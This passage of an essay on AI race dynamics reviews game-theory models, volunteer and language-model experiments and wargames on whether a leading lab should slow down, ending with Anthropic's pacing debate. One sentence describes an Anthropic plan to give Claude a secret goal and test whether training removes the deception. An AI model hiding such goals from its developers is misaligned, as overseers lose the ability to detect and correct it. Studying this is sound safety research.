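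Knowing that a rival is close is different from having its results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A disaster at any lab ruins them all, and finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common speed rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. The labs would slow to the same pace without a rule if they all published their capability findings immediately.

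In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, two equally capable labs take no precautions when they know they are level, because either can always get ahead by cutting precautions a little more. Under Gan's ideal form of openness, nobody can get ahead, since anything one lab discovers reaches the others at once. Gan accepts that real releases fall short of this. They come with a delay, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read them too. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a later paper by Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 model, is warier. It argues that openness about safety measures is plausibly good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrives. The two views are compatible if partial openness brings labs closer together but still lets each of them try to pull ahead at the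 end. Partial openness of that kind seems to be what labs could realistically manage, so Gan's result gives them little reason to publish more of their capability research piecemeal.

### When the trailing lab doubts the leader's precautions

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each lab's precautions work as well as its rivals think they do. The extension below, which is not in their paper, drops that assumption for the case where capabilities are public.

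Suppose the trailing lab thinks that the leader's precautions work only a fraction *k* as well as claimed. This is distrust of the leader's ability. If the leader claims a safety of *s*, the trailing lab expects the leader's system to work with probability *ks*, so staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*ks* to it. Overtaking is still worth *s* − gap, because the trailing lab trusts its own precautions. The highest safety at which it will not undercut the leader is now

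*s* = gap/(1 − *k*(1 − *e*)).

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.40 if the trailing lab believes its claims, and about 0.27 if *k* is one half. The risk of disaster therefore rises from 60 to 73 per cent, even if the leader's precautions work. If two labs with a *μ* of 1 doubt each other this much, the average risk rises from 42 to 56 per cent.

The formula is gap/*e* with *e* replaced by 1 − *k*(1 − *e*). Distrust therefore acts like extra enmity. For example, a *k* of one half turns an enmity of 0.5 into an effective enmity of 0.75. The next table shows how distrust and enmity combine, again for a gap of 0.2.

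| Leader's safety | Trailing lab believes the leader's claims | Thinks the precautions work half as well | Thinks they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Enmity 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the top row, the two labs have no rivalry, so each would be just as happy for the other to succeed. But if the trailing lab thinks the leader's precautions work half as well as claimed, the leader takes the same risk as it would against a rival that trusted its precautions and had an enmity of 0.5. In the bottom row, distrust changes nothing because the trailing lab already considers the leader's success a disaster.

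The trailing lab's doubt does this damage only if it doubts the leader's methods more than its own. If it thinks everyone's methods, including its own, work half as well as claimed, it also expects half as much from overtaking, and the two reductions cancel. The leader's opinion of the trailing lab doesn't matter here, because the leader would rather win regardless.

If the trailing lab is right to be suspicious, the leader's true chance of success is half of 0.27, or about 13 per cent. If the trailing lab had wrongly believed the leader, the chance would have been half of 0.40, or 20 per cent. Justified suspicion makes the outcome worse in this model because the trailing lab can respond only by speeding up. Suspicion would be more useful if it led to an inspection.

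A leader can therefore make itself safer by convincing the trailing lab that its precautions work. In the example, raising *k* from one half to 1 lifts the leader's safety from 0.27 to 0.40 without any new safety technique. If the doubt persisted, the leader would have to widen its gap from 0.2 to 0.3 to get the same improvement. Reassuring the rival may be easier than gaining another month of lead. Tan's saviour premium comes from the same kind of belief, but it makes the doubting lab hurry its own deployment, whereas here the doubt makes the other lab less safe.

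Sharing the prize raises the leader's safety, whereas distrust lowers it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a promise by every lab to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, and finds that this acts like a cut in enmity. If labs pledge half the prize and value the donated half at half as much as money they keep, an enmity of 0.5 becomes 0.25. At a gap of 0.2, this raises the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.80. But if the trailing lab thinks the leader's precautions work half as well as claimed, the same pledge raises the leader's safety only from 0.27 to 0.32, because a share of the prize is worth little to a lab that expects the leader's system to fail.

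All these figures assume that every lab feels the same enmity. If enmity varies, the lab that limits the leader's safety may not be the one in second place. Suppose the second lab is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.5, and a third lab is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1. The second lab would undercut the leader only if the leader's safety were above 0.40, but the third would do so at anything above 0.30. If the leader reassures only its nearest rival, a more hostile lab further back may still limit how safe the leader can be.

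### When the fastest lab can still lose

In the 2013 model the lab with the highest score always wins, so when the top two are close, a small difference in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the outcome. They write about two states building a military technology, but they keep the rest of the model, so their results also apply to two labs. A parameter *m*, called decisiveness, determines how much a lead in score improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73 per cent chance if *m* is 5 and 88 per cent if it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance approaches certainty and the model becomes the original one, in which the leader's safety level is gap/*e*.

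Labs are usually safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting corners then improves a lab's odds by less. Gan finds the same in a different model. With three labs, halving the prize's sensitivity to arrival dates cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, and doubling the sensitivity raises it to 81 per cent.

Luck also weakens the curse of too much information. Emery-Xu and colleagues still find that learning their own capabilities never makes labs safer, but that making rivals' capabilities public raises the risk only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public information mainly lets labs that are far apart see the gap and compete less hard. In the example they simulate, with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, making capabilities public starts to raise the risk when *m* passes 6. Even then the difference may be small. For two labs with those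 values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which assume no luck, give a risk of about 49 per cent whether capabilities are secret or public. A lab that wants to keep its progress secret for safety needs to show that its race is decisive and that capability differences matter much more than corner-cutting.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects from the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping that the United States would give up the race. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented much of this buildup. In the case of the Sputnik satellite, accurate information sped up a race. Its launch in 1957 showed that the Soviet space programme was further along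 than the United States had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite project that he had been content to let run slowly. These cases were picked to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it, but the missile race suggests that a lab that exaggerates its progress to discourage a rival could make the rival speed up instead.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. Early in the Second World War, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the Americans hid their work and accepted more risk. If the same happens with AI, labs will be under the most pressure to cut corners late in the race, when they can see what remains to be done and the systems are most dangerous.

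### Several dangerous systems, and more than one decision

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, with up to the same weight as the winner's. With two labs, equal weights raise the risk of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent at an enmity of 1, and from 0 to 25 per cent at an enmity of 0.5, if nobody knows any lab's capability, luck plays no part and *μ* is 1. Each lab takes fewer precautions because part of their benefit goes to its rival if the rival wins.

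This seems to contradict the earlier finding that a lab whose rival is certain to race may do better to pause when each system carries its own risk, but the labs have different choices in the two cases. A lab that pauses removes its own system's risk from the total, while both labs in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model must build and can choose only how careful to be. The danger that any lab could cause a disaster gives a lab a reason to stay out of the race, but it makes the labs that stay in less careful.

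In Gan's model, where any lab can cause the disaster, the chance of catastrophe rises as more labs join the race, from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. These figures assume that a given level of research carries the same total hazard however many labs share it. If each new lab brings its own hazard instead, each may slow down a little as others enter, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises with every lab from one to five.

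Finally, each lab in the 2013 model chooses its level of safety only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real labs might reach the same result gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other. But labs that decide repeatedly can also slow down partway through the race, and a lab that sees its rival slow down can do the same. A lab may also become much more careful once it believes that its own next system is dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between countries, finds that a trailing country that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In such a race, the leader has less to fear from the rival behind it than one would estimate from gap/*e*.

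## Predicting what a lab that has fallen behind will do

The formula gap/*e* assumes that a trailing lab works out its best response to the leader and follows it. People under pressure may act differently, and a leader deciding whether to slow down needs some idea of what they will do. Researchers can't test this on real labs, but they have run smaller experiments with paid volunteers, language models and role-playing teams.

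### Races in which players copy success

The theory behind the volunteers' game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which uses evolutionary game theory. Each member of a large population follows a fixed strategy, without calculating, and tends to switch to the strategies of others who earn more. The players race in pairs. Unsafe development is *s* times as fast as safe development, but a player that relies on it loses all its winnings with probability *p*.

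Suppose the prize *B* is worth far more than what players earn along the way, and safe players need *W* rounds to finish. Two safe players split the prize, so each earns *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two unsafe players finish *s* times as fast but lose everything with probability *p*, so each earns an average of (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*) per round. Two safe players therefore earn more than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe player racing a safe one finishes first and, unless it loses everything, takes the whole prize. If half the population is unsafe, safe players earn more on average only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

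When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between the two, unsafe play takes over the population even though everyone would earn more if nobody played unsafe. The upper threshold rises with the number of racers, because one unsafe player can beat all the safe players in its group.

The model also has players that begin safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. They resemble a lab that would rather be careful but speeds up to avoid falling further behind. In a short race, they do no better against unsafe rivals than players that are always safe, because they never catch up after falling behind in the first round. In a long race, where income earned during the race matters more than the final prize, both they and the always-safe players do much better.

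*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version in which players race only against their neighbours in a network. Unsafe play became less common when a few players had many competitors and most had few. In short races, a small number of well-connected players committed to safety could lead many of the others to play safely. This is hard to apply to a handful of labs that all compete with one another. The effect also almost disappears if the model divides each player's winnings by its number of competitors. This version also leaves out the copiers, so no player reacts to falling behind.

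### The race with paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Every round paid a few points, more for Unsafe than for Safe. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

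The winner then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. The risk was the share of its choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine, with a maximum of 60 per cent, had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser always kept its round payments.

The table gives a player's average points if both players stick to one choice for the whole race.

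| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent this is an assurance game, so Safe is better only if a player is confident enough that its rival will also be Safe. The confidence needed is 68 per cent in the first case and only 3 per cent in the second. Players who can change course can also choose Unsafe once against a rival that is always Safe, and win by half a step at little risk.

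Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting their data. They expected players to choose Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, and players' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at either level, even though two players who always did so at 90 per cent would end up with about a ninth of what they could have had.

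The figure was 64 per cent in the 10 per cent condition, which the researchers added later. That group also had a very different mix of nationalities. The difference between the conditions is not statistically significant in the main regression, which controls for nationality.

### What the players responded to

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a researcher who looks for enough of them will find some by chance. Their main regression covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

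A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if its rival had just done so. For players who were roughly level with their rival and had themselves just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only in some circumstances. When both players had just chosen Safe, the coefficient is −0.296 for each step of lead (*p* = 0.048), so a player one step behind had odds of choosing Unsafe about a third higher than a player who was level. The regression lets the effect of a lead depend on the previous round, and adding up the published coefficients gives the following.

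| Choices in the previous round | Change in log-odds of Unsafe per step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 |

The sums in the last three rows have no margins of error, so their exact sizes mean little. The change of sign is more informative, because the term that produces most of it is statistically significant (0.466, *p* = 0.011). Players who had just chosen Safe tended to take more risk when behind, while players who had just chosen Unsafe tended, if anything, to take more when ahead. This difference makes the paper's title too strong, as does the slightly positive coefficient on a lead in a simpler version of the regression that ignores the previous round's combination of choices.

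The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the player's disposition. Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so the players in front include many who like choosing Unsafe. Players whose first choice was Unsafe had about a quarter higher odds of choosing it in later rounds, though this difference falls just short of statistical significance in the full regression. Some players seem to have started with a habit, or an expectation about their rival, before seeing the rival act.

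The type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered gives weaker results. With a separate baseline level of Unsafe play for each pair, the estimated effect of the rival is 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) and that of a lead is −0.286 (*p* = 0.064), neither of which is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The smaller estimate for the rival isn't necessarily more accurate, since two players who copy each other will end up with similar levels of Unsafe play, and this regression may attribute some of that similarity to the pair's baseline instead of the rival's effect.

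A leader mainly wants to know whether its own restraint would calm the rival or encourage it to overtake. As a rough answer from the main regression, a player one step behind tended to show more restraint when the leader did. If that player had just chosen Safe, its odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.5 times as high after the leader chose Unsafe as after the leader chose Safe. If it had just chosen Unsafe, the ratio was about 2.6.

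That is encouraging for a leader worried that the trailing side will race while the leader waits, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. But it is only an association, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting their coefficients as the effect of one round's choice on the next.

### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han also contributed to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which seven language models played the two-player race against copies of themselves. The study compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people from the original experiment.

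| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but its choices depend much less on the rival's last move. Pham and colleagues used five facts about the race to predict each choice. The rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight in predicting people's choices and 7 per cent in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Sonnet 5 was much less reckless than people but came closest to them on this measure, at 51 per cent. GPT-5-nano's choices depended mostly on the gap between the players.

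People also varied far more than any single model. A clustering program sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, whereas two patterns covered every Claude Opus 5 race and 93 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's. A leading lab has to predict one rival, so this variety limits what it can learn from the human average.

Claude Opus 5 played closer to the predictions of evolutionary theory than people did. It chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90. The evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for their experiment predicts that, if players reliably copy success, they will choose Unsafe 99 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 98 per cent at 60 and 2 per cent at 90. The human data show no comparable drop, and the model fits them only when it assumes much more random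 behaviour. People seem to copy their rivals, as the theory assumes, but to respond less sharply to danger than it predicts.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was in front or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often in front (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). They suspect the reversal reflects the same selection problem as in the human data, with the most reckless players ending up in front.

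Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's measured appetite for risk predicted almost nothing. A lab that asks a language model what its rival will do may therefore learn more about the model and the prompt than about the rival.

It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. The researchers' main test of understanding used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. The seven models in the comparison may do better, but making choices that look sensible wouldn't prove that they understood the game.

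### Teams with more than two choices

A real trailing lab can speed up or hold back, but it can also steal or sabotage the leader's work, or ask a government to step in. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what people did in a game that allowed such moves. In the game, *Intelligence Rising*, teams typically play the United States, China and an AI company from each country. The paper draws on 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024, at least 39 of which included someone working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

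When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They urged governments to take safety seriously while putting most of their own research effort into capability, then hurried to add the missing safety work near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to delay, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

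In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The attackers were usually a government and its company acting together, so this is weaker evidence of how two American labs would behave. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, so a leader can lose its lead to a rival that takes no extra risks in its own development. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity then broke it.

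These games are useful for finding moves that a two-choice experiment leaves out, but they are a poor guide to how often real labs would make them. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' moves and then supplied the findings. They filled in standard record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Players were trying to win within a few hours and faced no real consequences. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that real labs may be more patient, though Anthropic delayed training, while the teams in the game refused to delay deployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that some teams paused at an earlier stage, and that those games often ended better.

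### How labs differ from the volunteers

In the volunteers' race, playing Unsafe could hurt only the player who did it, and only if that player won. Someone with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the higher payments at no risk. This incentive, rather than fear of losing, may explain some of the Unsafe play by people who were behind. Weak labs in Armstrong and colleagues' model take few precautions for a similar reason, but a real trailing lab would suffer if its own system or the leader's caused a disaster.

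A small change to the experiment's payoffs, not made in the paper, shows how much this could matter. In this version of the 60 per cent condition, a setback also takes 100 points from each player, whoever caused it. If both players always choose Unsafe, a single draw decides whether there is a setback.

| Maximum risk 60% | Harm falls only on the careless winner | Each player also loses 100 |
|---|---|---|
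| Both Safe | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | −54.6 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 48.6 | −11.4 |
| Both Unsafe | 27.2 | −32.8 |
| **Confidence needed that the rival will be Safe** | **68%** | **24%** |

The extra harm cancels out if the rival is Unsafe, as in Tan's model, but it makes Unsafe much less attractive against a Safe rival. Han and colleagues found that sharing the setback made no difference in a short race, presumably because the loser had little left to lose. Shared danger should therefore make a trailing lab more willing to hold back than a volunteer was, as long as it thinks the two labs are about equally dangerous. It is less certain that the lab would act on this, since the volunteers behaved the same at 60 and 90 per cent, even though the confidence they needed differed even more between those two levels.

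Nobody told the volunteers that their rival was careless, either. An Unsafe choice showed that the rival was moving faster and risking only its own winnings, so the other player had nothing to fear except losing the race. The experiment therefore measures how people react to a rival's speed. A lab that distrusts the leader's methods has another reason to hurry, which is Tan's saviour premium. The leader may do little to remove that reason by slowing down, because a trailing lab that thinks the leader's safety work is useless will expect the leader to cause a disaster at either speed.

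The volunteers also saw each other's choices accurately and immediately, whereas labs have to infer them from product releases, announcements and gossip. If trailing labs copy what they believe the leader is doing, they won't slow down in response to a slowdown they haven't noticed, and a false rumour that the leader is cutting corners could lead them to cut corners too.

Players in the experiment could not pause. A player who chose Safe still moved forward one step per round, so the evidence is about how fast players chose to go, not whether they would stop. A player one step ahead who chose Safe against an Unsafe rival would still be ahead after one round and level after two. If the leader had been able to stop completely, the rival would have overtaken it in the first round.

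## Deciding whether the leader should slow down

When the leading lab pauses, the trailing lab narrows the gap, but safety research also gains on both labs. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends mostly on what the trailing lab does once it catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second model by Fudenberg and Koh from September 2026, covers two labs that can speed up, slow down, stop and restart whenever they like. In their earlier model, a firm that stopped could not restart.

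### A race against a moving safety threshold

Each lab chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is its speed added up over time, so a lab that races for half a unit of time gains 0.5. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the labs do.

Disaster cannot happen while the more capable lab is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate is constant or increases with the lab's distance from the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both labs' profits. Pacing means staying at the threshold as it rises at speed *g*. The danger comes from systems that already exist, so a lab that pauses above the threshold still risks disaster until the threshold catches up.

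Until then, a lab's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's rises. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both labs earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*, and they care about disaster only because it ends those profits.

If both labs race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − *g*, and their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Two labs that are level at the threshold should pace if the hazard of racing is greater than this extra growth. But a lab that takes its rival's course as given sees a bigger reward for racing, (1 − *g*)*α*, because it ignores the damage to the rival's profits. These two quantities are the cutoffs in the main theorem. The table compares them with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the actual, changing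 hazard does.

| Effective hazard | What can last between two labs |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing, depending on what each lab expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing; racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium |

The middle row is an assurance game played continuously. Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient labs all make pacing easier to sustain, but they do not always remove the bad equilibrium, in which the labs race. If the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the labs.

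### What a small lead is worth

The paper works through a case in the middle row, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If two level labs pace together along the threshold, their profits grow at 0.5 and the labs discount them at 3, so each lab's future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 per unit of current profit. If they race, profits grow at 1 but the labs also face the hazard, so each lab's future is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, and both would rather pace.

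Suppose lab A is on the threshold and lab B is 0.1 behind. If A paces and B races, B draws level after 0.2 units of time. If B keeps racing after that, A has to start racing again, having lost its lead in return for a short period of safety. Slowing down is then worth 0.340 to A, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If B instead paces once it is level, slowing down is worth 0.370 to A. The paper does not give the 0.370 figure, but it follows from the formulas in the appendix, as do the rows for larger leads below.

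| A's lead | A races at once | A slows and B paces once level | A slows and B never stops | Confidence A needs that B will pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.345 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.345 | 0.344 | 0.335 | No confidence is enough |

A leader with a small lead risks little by slowing down, so it needs only a modest chance that B will reciprocate. With a larger lead it has more to lose, so it needs a better chance. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result that a bigger gap makes the leader safer, because the leader in their model takes precautions and still wins, whereas here it waits until its lead is gone.

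B races until it catches up with A even in the equilibrium where both labs end up pacing, because a smaller gap makes A more willing to wait. B would race at this stage even if it fully intended to pace later, so its speed doesn't prove bad faith, though a leader that distrusts B might think it does. A learns more about B's intentions from whether B keeps racing once it has caught up.

The model's numbers are only illustrative. If labs discount profits at 30 per cent a year, one unit of time is ten years, so A's lead of 0.1 is a year of full-speed work. Racing instead of pacing then adds only five percentage points to both labs' annual profit growth, and real labs could easily gain more. If the extra growth were 50 points a year, two labs that cared only about profit would pace together only if racing carried a hazard of at least 0.5 a year, or about a 39 per cent chance of disaster within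 the first year. The model is therefore not very reassuring about such labs. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to sustain if labs also count the harm to everyone else, which the heads of the leading labs say they do.

### When the leader would rather never wait

The best policy for the leader (A) is to race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pause until either the threshold or the trailing lab (B) catches up. If B catches up first, both labs pause until the threshold reaches them, then advance with it. If the threshold catches up first, A advances with it alone until B catches up.

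Racing a little way past the threshold before pausing can make sense if the hazard starts near zero and climbs gradually, because A keeps its lead for longer at little risk. If the hazard jumps to its full level as soon as A crosses, A gains nothing by delaying the pause, so it should pause at once or not at all.

If A is too far above the threshold, it does better not to wait at all. A pause that starts at a distance *D* above the threshold lasts *D*/*g*, and throughout it the labs give up growth while the hazard continues. In the worked case, where the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, the formulas imply that two level labs will wait if they are less than about 0.65 above the threshold. Beyond that they race forever, although the danger is greater there. If the hazard were instead 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, they would wait only if they were less than about 0.06 above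 it, because going further would add no danger.

A lab that thinks it may need to slow down should therefore do so early, before the wait becomes too long to be worthwhile. This assumes that *g* stays the same during a pause. If a lab used the pause to move staff and computing power into safety work, the threshold would rise faster and a longer wait could be worthwhile. Amodei's view that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk implies that *g* can be high.

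### Why the trailing lab would stop once level

B has an incentive to pace because A would race if B did. Suppose each lab plans to pace as long as both have always paced, and to race forever once either one races. If B speeds up, A follows immediately, and the value of B's future falls from 0.400 to 0.345. B gains by speeding up only if it can hide its progress long enough to build a lead.

The threat works only if B believes it, so racing must be A's best response when B races. That is true when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in this range two labs on the threshold can pace permanently if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each of them as a mutual race, at every level of capability they will reach. Above the upper cutoff the threat is not credible, because A would do better to slow down even if B kept racing. But the labs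 don't need the threat there, since each is willing to pace whatever the other has done.

In the middle range, the leader should not promise to go slowly whatever B does, because that would remove B's main reason to stop. The leader has to be willing to race again, and B has to know this.

Under some conditions, a lab is also protected without having to threaten its rival. If A and B are level and A pauses, B takes the lead. B would lose its own profits in a disaster, so it has a reason to stop before the danger becomes too great, which also protects A. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* applies this argument repeatedly to show that every equilibrium guarantees each lab a minimum payoff and limits the chance of disaster by any given date, provided that safety research moves at more than half the labs' top speed and the labs discount the future heavily enough.

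This protection depends on B's judgement. If B underestimates the danger, or would not stop even when stopping was in its interest, A has given the lead to the lab least likely to use it carefully.

### When the leader thinks the trailing lab is less safe

The model has a single threshold, so a given level of capability is equally dangerous whether A or B has it. A leader that distrusts B's safety practices would reject this assumption. The following extension is an inference from the model and does not appear in the paper.

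Suppose A thinks that B's precautions are poor enough to create an extra hazard of 0.4 once B has caught up, even if both labs then pace. Suppose also, as the paper does, that only the most capable system can cause a disaster, and that A starts with its lead of 0.1. Pacing beside B is now worth 1/(2.5 + 0.4) = 0.345 instead of 0.400, which lowers the value of slowing down from 0.370 to 0.340. A would rather race, even if it were certain that B would pace. Racing and slowing down are worth the same to A when the extra hazard is about 0.32, so in this example slowing down is still worthwhile if A thinks B's system, when paced, is less than about a third as dangerous as an all-out race.

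Slowing down becomes the better choice for A if B's system is just as dangerous in second place. If the extra hazard of 0.4 applies from the start, whether B is level or behind, and racing still carries a constant hazard of 0.9, then racing is worth 0.303 to A and slowing down is worth 0.320. As in the earlier example where each system carried an independent risk, racing only adds A's danger to B's. Distrust is therefore a reason to stay ahead only if being ahead stops the rival's system from doing harm, for instance because customers and governments switch to the leader's system.

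A leader with a large enough lead can also avoid the choice by pacing for a while, letting B gain some ground, and racing again while still in front. B never reaches the frontier, so if only the most capable system matters, A's doubts about B are no reason to avoid the delay. Against a rival that never stops, the delay is worthwhile only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. For example, with a hazard of 1.5, racing at once is worth 0.286. If A has a lead of 0.1 and uses half of it to pace, the value rises to 0.298. If it has a lead of 0.3 and uses 0.2, the value rises to 0.319. A lab that counts the harm to other people as well as its own lost profits should find such a delay worthwhile at a lower hazard.

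Anthropic has done something like this. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces Amodei's October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had the first models of a powerful new class, called Mythos, in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, it shared them with a limited group of partners so that the partners could improve their defences. He estimated that Anthropic probably lost a large part of a several-month lead by waiting. The case fits the model imperfectly, because Anthropic held back a product and may have kept developing its successors at full speed.

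### The argument for staying in front

Many people at Anthropic think a careful lab should never let a less careful one overtake it. The company's founders had a version of this idea from the beginning. Vox's 2023 report *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes their belief that leading on safety requires building the most advanced models, not just writing about them. It also describes an Anthropic team's plan to give a version of Claude, the company's AI model, a secret goal and then test whether standard training would remove the deception. Researchers can only run such a test on a model that can deceive them.

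Amodei's argument is mainly about influence. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success and others adopt them. He told Calvin that this works far better when the company is at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei adds that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. If so, it matters who is in front. In September, he also cited his worry about authoritarian states as a reason to build the technology at all.

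These arguments don't all require first place. Safety researchers need access to a very capable model, but a lab two months behind has one too. A lab close behind the leader can also influence other labs. For example, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies usually take more interest in the practice afterwards. This works only if talented people want to work at Anthropic, which they may even if it doesn't have the best model. thezvi's December reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the same point, that a lab can race to the top from second place or joint first.

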